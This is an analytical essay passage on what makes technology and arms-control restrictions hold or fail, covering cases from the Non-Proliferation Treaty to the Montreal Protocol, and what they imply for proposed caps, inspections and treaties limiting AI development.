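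| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics boards |

Social norms were powerful in all three, especially when regulators could enforce them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* adds that a few scientists can be very influential early on. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years. Blocking the use of a technology also slowed its improvement, because engineers had fewer chances to learn. For example, nuclear plants stopped getting cheaper once countries built fewer of them.

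The researchers' main doubt is how much the people or companies tempted in these cases stood to gain. A faster vaccine would have been worth trillions of dollars to the world, but Pfizer could not have collected most of that. The researchers can't say whether the potential gain was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. If it was small, the cases resemble human cloning, which few people wanted badly enough to attempt.

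The project also deliberately looks for successes. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint happens, but three cases chosen as examples of restraint can't show how common it is.

### A correction attempted

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how far researchers can correct for selection. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and other early forecasts reached 25 to 30. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

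Forecasts are a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty, so the 16 to 21 predicted nuclear states that never appeared are weak evidence that it worked. Forecasters could count the countries able to build a bomb much more easily than the countries that wanted one. In *To Go Nuclear or Not*, Leah argues that the treaty had no effect on the choices of West Germany and Australia, which both had American nuclear protection. They stayed non-nuclear for strategic reasons and were therefore able to join.

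The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty's compliance record has the same weakness, since it doesn't show how many members wanted the bomb. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that only North Korea has withdrawn and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

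Statistical studies disagree about whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduced proliferation. Of 13 earlier studies listed in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. There have been so few nuclear weapons programmes that changing the assumed start date of one or two secret ones can change the results.

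In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for differences between countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and those that didn't. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, based on its circumstances, and used those estimates to match members with similar non-members. A regression on the matched sample put the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, a reduction of 83%.

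CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, but still doubts that anyone can fully answer the question. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to look like one that doesn't, so the matching may pair countries with very different intentions. If the members wanted the bomb less to begin with, 83% is too high. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. A smaller one could still shrink the effect.

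The estimate may also be too low, because some of the measures that support the treaty also restrain countries outside it. In Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, the former American official Robert Einhorn groups the treaty with the norm it created, export controls, inspections and the threat of sanctions. If export controls made it harder for India or Pakistan to buy equipment, comparing them with members would miss that part of the effect.

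The Rising Powers Initiative, a research programme on emerging powers, describes a model of how countries move through the stages of a weapons programme. In the model, the non-proliferation regime discouraged countries from starting a programme but made those that already had one less likely to give it up. Screening may also explain this finding, since the governments that press on despite the treaty are perhaps the most determined.

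The treaty probably reduced proliferation substantially. The evidence for this is stronger than the count of nuclear states alone, but the 83% figure does not measure the treaty's effect.

### Cases that influenced one another

The recombinant-DNA moratorium, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol, the nuclear test bans and the cloning bans are not five independent cases, because some of them influenced one another or had causes in common. Participants at Asilomar in 1975 thought the new convention had dealt with biological weapons, which made it easier to leave them off the agenda. The same improvement in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union led to both the convention and the 1974 limit on underground nuclear tests. The end of the Cold War then helped to stop nuclear tests and to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme.

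Such links make the success rate less certain, but they don't consistently push it up or down. Similarly, five kitchens fitted by one builder are weaker evidence about builders than five kitchens fitted by five. If *n* cases are all correlated with one another to degree *r*, they provide about as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent cases. With five cases and an invented correlation of 0.25, that is 5 / 2, or two and a half cases.

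These five cases are also famous ones, which people argue about because each makes a good story for one side or the other. A dull restriction that half worked would not have made the list. Since campaigners prefer successes and sceptics prefer failures, it is hard to say whether choosing famous cases raises or lowers the success rate.

### Restrictions that have not failed yet

A restriction still in force has succeeded so far but could still fail. Suppose ten countries have each banned a chemical. Five did so forty years ago, and three of those bans have since collapsed. The other five did so five years ago, and all of their bans survive. Seven of the ten bans are still in force, a success rate of 70%, but only two of the five older bans lasted forty years.

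Long survival is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a treaty with a 1% chance of collapsing each year still has a 61% chance of lasting 50 years and a 37% chance of lasting 100. Heninger, who is optimistic about bans, concedes in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that most of the historical evidence comes from pauses of about 50 years. He thinks this evidence is useful for judging a 100-year pause but much less useful for judging a 1,000-year one.

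Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty could still unravel. Lee and Nacht's *Challenges to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* lists great-power competition, the spread of nuclear technology and the growing burden on inspectors among the pressures on it. An essay in the journal *American Affairs* urges the United States to withdraw.

### What researchers can correct

Some of these distortions are fairly easy to reduce, while others depend on things that governments hide or never write down.

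| Distortion | Effect on the success rate | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Samples omit rejected proposals | Raises it | Start from a list of proposals, which exists for arms control |
| States join treaties they would obey anyway | Raises it | Match members with similar non-members; hidden intentions remain |
| Agreements demand little | Raises it | Compare the demands with earlier trends and plans |
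| People forget abandoned technologies | Lowers it | Search archives; many cases left no record |
| Cases influenced one another | Makes it less certain | Widen the margin of error |
| Restrictions may still fail | Raises it | Compare restrictions at the same age; later years remain unknown |

For weapons, the most important corrections are usually the hardest to make. Matching needs many similar countries, and too few resemble the Soviet Union for a comparison. Archives may eventually show which governments wanted a weapon and held back because of a treaty, but they open slowly and incompletely.

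The distortions that raise the rate probably outweigh the one that lowers it. Most of the forgotten technologies seem to have been abandoned because of cost, politics or disappointing results, so counting them would add few successful restrictions. Rates of 50% to 60% are therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate how often a demanding new proposal would be adopted and then change what powerful states do.

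## Which conditions separate the restrictions that held from those that failed?

An overall success rate is a poor guide to a new restriction if some kinds hold much more often than others. In Lippert's sample of European arms agreements, limits on particular places did far better than limits on a country's whole forces. Several researchers have tried to explain such differences, mostly for restrictions on weapons.

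### How badly armies want the weapon

Scharre and Lamberth attribute the results of the 44 attempts in their table to how desirable and how feasible each restriction was. Governments find a restriction *desirable* when a weapon seems horrible and isn't very useful. A weapon can seem horrible because it causes cruel injuries, kills civilians indiscriminately or upsets the political order. A restriction is *feasible* if governments can agree on a clear line, keep to it and check that others do, and if only a few countries have to take part.

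They think a weapon's military value matters most to whether a ban holds. Nearly all governments have given up poison gas, but nine keep nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering, because nothing else is as powerful. They argue that bans can also work on useful weapons. Gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and aim. Most governments gave up that advantage because it was modest and the enemy could respond with gas of its own. Syria's government used gas on its own people, who could not respond in the same way.

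Scharre and Lamberth built on lists by two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both treat a weapon's effectiveness as the main obstacle to restricting it. Watts lists six factors that make a weapon easier or harder to regulate, including how widely armies have deployed it and whether ordinary military medicine can treat the wounds. He stresses how disruptive a weapon is, arguing that powerful states often try to suppress weapons that threaten their position and rarely succeed. Crootof considers only outright bans and lists eight factors, including whether the weapon is the only way to achieve some goal. Her list also covers the ban itself, such as how narrow and clear it is and which countries join, whereas Watts concentrates on the weapon and how people react to it.

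The 1995 ban on blinding lasers met most of these conditions. Armies gave up little, because they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Negotiators banned lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently rather than setting a limit on power, so they didn't have to guess how lasers would develop. The ban is narrower than it sounds, since it exempts blinding that is a side effect of other military uses of lasers.

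The old rules for submarines failed because crews could not follow them safely. A submarine was supposed to surface, warn a merchant ship and take the ship's crew on board before sinking it. Germany tried this early in the First World War, but even a lightly armed merchant ship could threaten a submarine on the surface.

Limits on bombing cities were easy to break by accident. Lamberth and Scharre recount in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that Britain and Germany both held back from bombing populated areas at the start of the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler launched the Blitz, and neither side tried to hold back again.

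From cases like these, Lamberth and Scharre conclude that complete bans survive war better than rules that allow some uses of a weapon. The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow had very complicated rules, but those rules applied in peacetime and only two countries had to agree on them. Whether an agreement was legally binding seems to have mattered little, while fear of retaliation mattered much more. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

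One weakness of this account is that nobody can measure desirability directly. If we infer that a weapon was valuable because a government kept it, we can't then use that value to explain why the government kept it. The account is more convincing when we have separate evidence of what armies thought, as we do for the American germ weapons that Nixon's advisers considered slow and unreliable.

### Why an honest country might refuse inspectors

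Arms races are expensive. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2% of everything it produced. Two rivals that each build 100 missiles could often have kept the same balance with ten each and saved the money, so it is odd that rivals rarely agree to build fewer.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that governments refuse to let inspectors go wherever they like because inspectors see more than they came to see. A team looking for banned missiles at an air base also learns where the fuel is, how many aircraft work and which gate has no guard. Arms control's rarity is usually explained by each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a government that means to comply could ease that fear by giving inspectors free access.

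They set this out in a mathematical model with two countries, one that might build a weapon and one that watches it.

1. The watching country either attacks or offers concessions in return for restraint. An arms build-up of its own counts as an attack here, since both are costly ways to respond.
2. The other country decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer.
3. If it accepts, it can still try to build the weapon in secret. The attempt costs money and may fail.
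4. The watching country may or may not detect the attempt. Inspectors make detection more likely.
5. If it detects cheating, it withdraws the concessions or attacks. Otherwise the two countries repeat the process.

A deal has to satisfy two requirements. Under the *transparency requirement*, the watching country must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it. Under the *security requirement*, inspections must not reveal so much that the watching country would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal.

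In simplified symbols, let *q* be the chance of catching a cheat, *L* what the cheat loses if caught, and *T* what it expects to gain by cheating. Let *K* be what the deal is worth to the watching country, and *X*(*q*) what that country could gain by exploiting the inspections, which rises as they become more thorough. A deal is possible if some value of *q* satisfies both

*q* × *L* ≥ *T* and *X*(*q*) ≤ *K*.

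Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would gain 30 by cheating and lose 50 if caught, and that the deal is worth 20 to its rival. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection, *q*, reaches 30/50, or 60%. If the weapons factory stands alone, inspectors learn little else, and the rival could gain 25 × *q* from what they see. If the factory is inside the country's main air base, the rival could gain 40 × *q*.

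| Chance of catching a cheat | Cheat's expected loss (at least 30 needed) | Rival's gain, factory in a field (at most 20 allowed) | Rival's gain, factory on an air base (at most 20 allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| 50% | 25 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 60% | 30 | 15 | 24 |
| 80% | 40 | 20 | 32 |
| 90% | 45 | 22.5 | 36 |

Any level of inspection that catches between 60% and 80% of cheating will support a deal if the factory is in a field. No level will if the factory is on the air base, because inspections safe enough for the host catch at most 50% of cheating, too little to deter it. Coe and Vaynman call this conflict the *transparency–security trade-off*. It disappears if the rival's own spies and satellites can catch 60% of cheating, because then nobody needs to admit inspectors.

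The example fixes the concessions in advance, but in the full model the countries bargain over them. In that model, if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watching country would learn of a breach at once and could respond as it would have without a deal, so the cheating country would gain nothing and lose the concessions.

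### Three tests from history

Coe and Vaynman test the model on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They calculate that these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

Iraq suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, and the United States took this as proof of guilt. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. Inspectors needed to search his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons, but that office guarded him too. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether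 the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

This is good evidence that an honest refusal can look like cheating. Coe and Vaynman go further and say the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. That claim is harder to accept, because a government that had spent years trying to remove Saddam might have found other reasons to invade.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count the hulls. Aircraft were much harder to monitor because factories could switch quickly from airliners to bombers. Only inspections could have verified a limit on them, and Britain refused because inspectors would have found its stocks of war material dangerously low. One minister worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have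 made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

The Cold War evidence comes from comparing failed talks with later successes on similar weapons. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time to verify a ban on medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into their most sensitive factories. In the second round of talks, the Americans proposed intrusive inspections at only one missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

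The sensor is a convincing example of a technical solution to the trade-off. But by then the Soviet Union also had new leaders, who decided that their generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections. Leaders who already want a treaty may judge the risks more leniently, so the trade-off may have been milder partly because they wanted a deal. The model is also better at explaining why governments make agreements than why those agreements last. The naval treaties satisfied both requirements and still collapsed in the 1930s, when political changes in Japan and Germany led both countries to abandon them.

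### Telling a weapon from a civilian product

The warships and aircraft of the 1920s differed in how closely the military version resembled the civilian one. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) develop a general theory of this difference in *Dual Use Deception*. Nearly every military technology has some civilian use, so they ask which kinds of overlap cause trouble for restrictions.

A technology is *distinguishable* if outsiders can easily tell military from civilian use. This depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. A technology is *integrated* if armed forces and businesses use it for many purposes. Inspectors must look more closely at a technology that is hard to distinguish, and if it is also highly integrated, they will see more secrets when they do.

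Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. Some changed character over time, so the study covers 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, such as long-range rockets after 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | 16 cases, such as warships and tanks: many agreements, relying on spying or restricted inspections |
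| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, such as nuclear technology: some agreements, narrow in scope or with intrusive inspections | 5 cases, such as drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons, on which three rounds of talks failed, show why agreement is so hard there. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In talks in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators kept asking to ban the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it wasn't one. Close inspection might have settled the question, but by the 1980s the United States depended on satellites for much of its military and commercial activity and would not open them to inspection.

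Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Yet most countries accept inspections of their nuclear plants. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this is because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the armed forces and the economy, so an inspector who sees everything inside one learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

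The only agreement limiting a technology in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention. Its lack of inspections and the Soviet breach seem to fit the theory well, but the way Vaynman and Volpe classified biology weakens this result. Their appendix scores chemical and biological technology the same, as hard to distinguish, with few military uses and many civilian ones. They then put chemicals outside the dead zone and biology inside it, after studying how strongly each industry had resisted inspections. The 1993 chemical treaty has inspections and the biological one does not, so classifying them differently makes the theory fit better.

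They also date the wide use of biotechnology from 1953, although by their own account commercial genetic engineering took off only after 1973. Negotiators left inspections out of the Biological Weapons Convention before there was much of an industry to protect. Soviet secrecy probably mattered more at that stage, and company secrets became important later, when negotiators tried to add inspections.

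The theory does better with other technologies, but its two features can't explain everything. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, but in 1972 they agreed on a similar limit. Two studies that Vaynman co-wrote explain this differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe point to changes in the rockets. Early military missiles and space rockets used similar launch pads, but by the late 1960s the missiles were moving into underground silos, which made the two easy to tell apart. Both changes probably helped, and we can't tell from one success which mattered more.

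### When companies sell the technology

Most of this research concerns rival armies. A restriction on a commercial product must also overcome opposition from the firms that make it and the customers who want it. As Coe and Vaynman point out, the great powers could have made limits on tanks and bombers easier to verify by banning all motor vehicles. But no government would have given up lorries to make verification easier.

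Substitutes reduce the temptation to cheat. In the example above, a cheap substitute might cut the gain from cheating from 30 to 10. A 20% chance of detection would then be enough to deter cheating, and even the country with its factory on an air base could safely admit inspectors. New refrigerants made it easier to give up CFCs, and computer simulation made it easier to give up nuclear tests. But a substitute must do the same job for the people who would otherwise cheat. Nuclear weapons may have replaced germ weapons for the United States, but the Soviet Union wanted both.

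Concentrated production makes a restriction easier to negotiate and check. A handful of laboratories could join DNA from different organisms in 1974, and a small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs in the 1980s. A few large producers can also lobby hard against a restriction, so concentration helps most when they have something else to sell. Production may not stay concentrated, either. The unexpected CFC-11 emissions from eastern China came long after the main Western producers had stopped making the gas.

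Penalties for staying out of an agreement keep producers who join from losing business to those who don't. The Montreal Protocol penalized non-members by limiting trade with them, but this depended on non-members wanting to buy from members or sell to them. A small group of countries that banned a product the rest of the world could make for itself could not apply the same pressure.

Inspections can also expose companies' secrets. The chemical industry accepted inspections under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention partly because it was mature and already heavily regulated at home, so inspectors would learn little that competitors could use. Biotechnology firms had new discoveries to protect, and their opposition helped defeat proposed inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention.

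### Catching cheats and punishing them

Coe and Vaynman's emphasis on monitoring seems to conflict with the 2022 review of treaty studies by Hoffman and colleagues, in which only enforcement made a detectable difference, while oversight and transparency did not. Both could be right under the model, because a potential cheat weighs the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty, so monitoring has almost no effect if the penalty is tiny. When the penalty is 50, raising the chance of detection from 20% to 80% adds 30 to the expected loss. When the penalty is 5, the same increase adds only 3.

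The model assumes that the watching country will respond to cheating because its own safety is at stake. Military rivals usually have that incentive even if their treaty contains no penalties. A government that discovers child labour in another country is in no danger and will probably do nothing. Many of the studies in the review concern human rights, where better monitoring may document violations without reducing them. The review also counts enforcement only if it is part of the treaty, so it would leave out the threat that kept Britain and Germany from bombing each other's cities in early 1940.

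Two cases show what happens when a restriction lacks either verification or enforcement. The Soviet Union faced few consequences when the United States accused it of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Iraq faced sanctions, air strikes and finally invasion even though it had stopped its banned weapons programs, because nobody could establish whether it was complying.

The review is therefore good evidence against relying on countries' own reports, such as the yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, but much weaker evidence against inspections between rivals ready to act on the results.

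### The five cases compared

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Biological weapons | Ozone | Nuclear tests | Human cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little to gain by cheating | Yes, for a few months | For most countries, but not the Soviet Union | Increasingly | For open-air tests after 1963; for all tests, mainly after 1992 | For nearly everyone |
| Clear line | Fairly | On paper, but it depends on purpose | Yes | Yes | For babies; disputed for embryos |
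| Others can see cheating | If scientists publish | Rarely | Yes, in the air | Yes, except very small tests | Perhaps after a birth |
| Few parties needed | Yes | No | Few producers, many users | Yes, at first | No |
| Substitute | None, but the wait was short | Nuclear weapons, for some | New refrigerants | Underground tests, then simulation | IVF, for most couples |
| Penalty | Loss of reputation | Weak | Loss of trade | Rivals resume testing | Criminal law in some countries |
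| Aim achieved | Yes, on the main points | No | On course | Less fallout, but no end to the arms race | So far |

The Montreal Protocol eventually met almost every condition, while the Biological Weapons Convention lacked several of the most important ones. The cloning bans also lacked several, but a weak restriction can appear to work when hardly anyone wants the technology.

This table is easy to overinterpret because a condition can match all five outcomes by chance. A condition that has nothing to do with success, and has a 50% chance of being present in each case, would match all five with a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%. Watts and Crootof alone list fourteen factors. With fourteen independent, irrelevant conditions, the chance that at least one would match perfectly is about 36%. The real risk is higher, because whoever fills in the table already knows the outcomes and can resolve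 doubtful entries to fit them. For example, the Soviet Union's desire for biological weapons looks much more obvious now than it did to American negotiators in 1972.

Comparisons within a single period are more reliable because many other conditions stay the same. In the 1920s, the governments that limited battleships did not limit aircraft. In 1963, the three governments that banned nuclear tests in the air still allowed them underground. Both agreements restricted only what outsiders could see. But visibility was not the only difference. Aircraft were becoming more valuable to armies, and in 1963 the weapons laboratories could give up open-air tests because they could continue testing underground.

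## How closely does a restriction on AI resemble the past cases?

The best precedent for a restriction on AI depends on what the restriction would limit. Some restrictions would limit the use of huge computing centres, which outsiders can see, just as they could see battleships. Others would limit what researchers may study or how armies make decisions, which is much harder to observe.

| Restriction on AI | Recent example | Closest past case | Main difference |
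|---|---|---|---|
| Short pause by a few companies | OpenAI's 11-day halt in autumn 2026 | Recombinant-DNA moratorium | A company that stops may lose business to its rivals |
| National ban or licensing rule | An American bill to ban superintelligence | Cloning bans | Many people want the technology |
| Ban on one military use | An American and Chinese understanding on human control | Blinding-laser ban | Outsiders can't watch an army make a decision |
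| International cap on training | A draft treaty led by the United States and China | Limits on missiles and nuclear material | The same chips do ordinary commercial work |

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an American bill that Sanders and Casar proposed in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and Sanders intends to revive it in January. Governments easily opposed cloning babies because hardly anyone wanted a cloned child, whereas an AI ban would take away something that companies and customers want now.

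### A treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains how governments would enforce the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which caps training at 10²⁴ operations. The cap is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations to train.

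1. Governments find the AI chips that already exist, using sales records, electricity use, spies and whistleblowers, and track new chips from the factory.
2. Owners move any group of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities.
3. Inspectors check whether the chips are running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones.
4. Governments restrict research into better training methods and interview researchers to see whether they comply.
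5. Members keep chips and chip-making machines from countries outside the treaty, and use sanctions or stronger measures against anyone who tries to build superintelligence anyway.

The treaty would succeed if nobody built superintelligence until it was safe, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in *alignment*, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Experts would have to agree that the methods worked on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue the work.

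This aim leaves much less room for violations than that of the Montreal Protocol. When factories in China released banned CFC-11, the ozone layer recovered a little more slowly. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, one successful secret project could cause the whole disaster. As an invented example, suppose that ten countries each have an independent 5% chance of secretly building it over twenty years. On average 95% of them would comply, which would be excellent compliance for a treaty protecting the ozone layer. But the chance that none of the ten would build it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

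Almost every country would also have to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A deal between the United States and China alone might gain a couple of years. They concede that their proposed treaty would delay useful AI, expose sensitive information and give up the American lead. They judged that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign it.

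### Who wants AI, and how much

Far more money depends on AI than depended on cloning or germ weapons. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it on AI data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. AI companies could keep selling their existing models if they stopped training, but their valuations depend on investors expecting further breakthroughs, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out.

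Armed forces want AI too, whereas Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons slow and unreliable. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that the American lead is the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI), Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says that China's army has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its enemies.

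In these respects AI is most like the aircraft of the 1920s. Factories could switch from civilian to military models, and governments failed to limit them. A general-purpose AI model doesn't even need a separate military version. By Vaynman and Volpe's criteria, AI belongs in the "dead zone", where states have almost never reached agreement.

Restricted AI also has no full substitute. The draft treaty would leave existing models running and exempt specialised systems, such as those that drive cars. These systems might satisfy many customers, much as new refrigerants satisfied people who wanted cold food, but they would do little for a government that wants a more capable system than its rival has.

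### What outsiders can see

AI compares more favorably on the number of parties a restriction would have to cover. Perhaps a dozen companies, nearly all American or Chinese, train the most capable models. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance AI research.

But finished models spread easily. According to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026), Amazon unveiled Ergo, a large model that anyone may download and modify, on 1 December 2026. A government can close a factory that makes CFCs, but nobody can recall every copy of a model. The treaty would restrict new training, not copies already released, so it would have to take effect before anyone released a model dangerous enough to need recalling.

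The chip supply is concentrated, which makes a restriction easier to enforce. Bessent says the most advanced chip China may buy from the American company Nvidia is the H200, Nvidia's second-best, and that China's own chips are probably many years behind. On 16 November 2026 the United States tightened its limits again, including those on computing power that Chinese organisations rent abroad. These controls show that one country can restrict access to the best chips, but they also give China a strong reason to make its own. Bessent reports few Chinese orders for the H200. If China succeeds in making its own advanced chips, inspectors will have a second supply chain to watch.

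A large data centre is hard to hide because of its size and its demand for electricity. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites data showing that the fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took around four months, whereas battleships took years. Seeing the building doesn't reveal whether forbidden training is happening inside, because the same chips can run an existing model for customers one day and train a new one the next, and the two uses look alike from outside. A nuclear explosion is easier to police because it is itself the forbidden act, and sensors on the other side of the world can detect it.

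### Better methods under the same cap

Developers could also get around a cap on computation by using more efficient training methods, which researchers keep finding. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes *C* operations to train today will take *C*/3*ᵗ* operations after *t* years, and will fit under a cap of 10²⁴ operations after log(*C*/10²⁴)/log 3 years.

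| Operations needed today | Years until the same ability fits under the cap |
|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁴ (DeepSeek-R1) | 1.3 |
| 10²⁵ | 2.1 |
| 10²⁶ | 4.2 |
| 10²⁷ | 6.3 |

Over ten years, the computing power needed would fall about 59,000-fold, and ordinary computers might eventually be enough. Progress could be slower under a cap, because researchers would have fewer chances to test methods at scale. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

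This is why the draft treaty restricts research as well as training. Its limits on chips resemble controls on nuclear material, which inspectors can count. Its limits on research resemble the Biological Weapons Convention, because whether the work is legal depends on its purpose, and a small team can do it almost anywhere. Scher and colleagues consider the small number of qualified researchers an advantage for verification. But Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and stayed secret until a defector exposed it.

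Physicists tried a similar restriction before the atomic bomb existed, when Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their results on nuclear fission secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study that found his efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best.

### Counting chips as inspectors count uranium

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed inspection under agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, agreements limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. For each kind of agreement, the strongest inspection system in wide use has had no known major failure. These systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating and caught all of them.

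When nuclear inspectors had weaker powers, they concentrated on the plants that governments declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments gave inspectors much greater powers. No country built a weapon through a programme that inspectors had missed, because others discovered the programme or the government gave it up first.

The few detected attempts to cheat are a small sample, and nobody can count the attempts that went undetected. Governments also accepted the strongest inspections mainly where they already wanted the agreement to work. The record shows that rivals can verify such limits once they have decided to, but it gives little evidence of how often they make that decision.

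Baker argues that AI inspections could face obstacles no worse than those nuclear inspections faced, provided the rules cover only training that needs thousands of specialised chips. Companies would worry about revealing secrets, but the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. By Baker's rough calculation, AI inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones or less. For this conclusion to hold, engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check what a chip has been doing without revealing its owner's data, and governments would have to start with a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly, as they did with nuclear material.

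Engineers had not finished the first of these preparations by late 2025. Scher and colleagues say remote checks on chips are at an early stage, and warn that an owner could defeat some of them by not updating the chip's software. Their treaty would therefore begin with inspectors who have constant physical access. Finke hopes for a bolder system, in which members would jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI hardware, so that any of them could stop training by withholding a key. But Finke assumes that negotiators will have to manage without it. Governments have done even less about the second preparation, since they have no AI inspection system to expand.

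Even perfect chip inspections would not reveal whether a model is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this with inspections of Soviet missiles, where inspectors could tell banned types from permitted ones by the neutrons the warheads gave off. No instrument can do the same for an AI model, because researchers can't yet read a model's internal workings well enough to convince one another.

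This is a serious objection to rules about what a model can do. The bill by Sanders and Casar, for instance, would ban systems that match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A regulator would have to decide how broad a range counts, then measure whether a system covers it. The objection is weaker against a cap on computation, which inspectors could check by counting. But a cap works only while computation remains a good guide to danger, and better training methods weaken that link every year.

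### Is the nuclear comparison any use?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the usual objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies play a large part in developing it, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. It also changes fast, and Fujimoto and Benz add that negotiations take so long that the technology may have changed before they finish.

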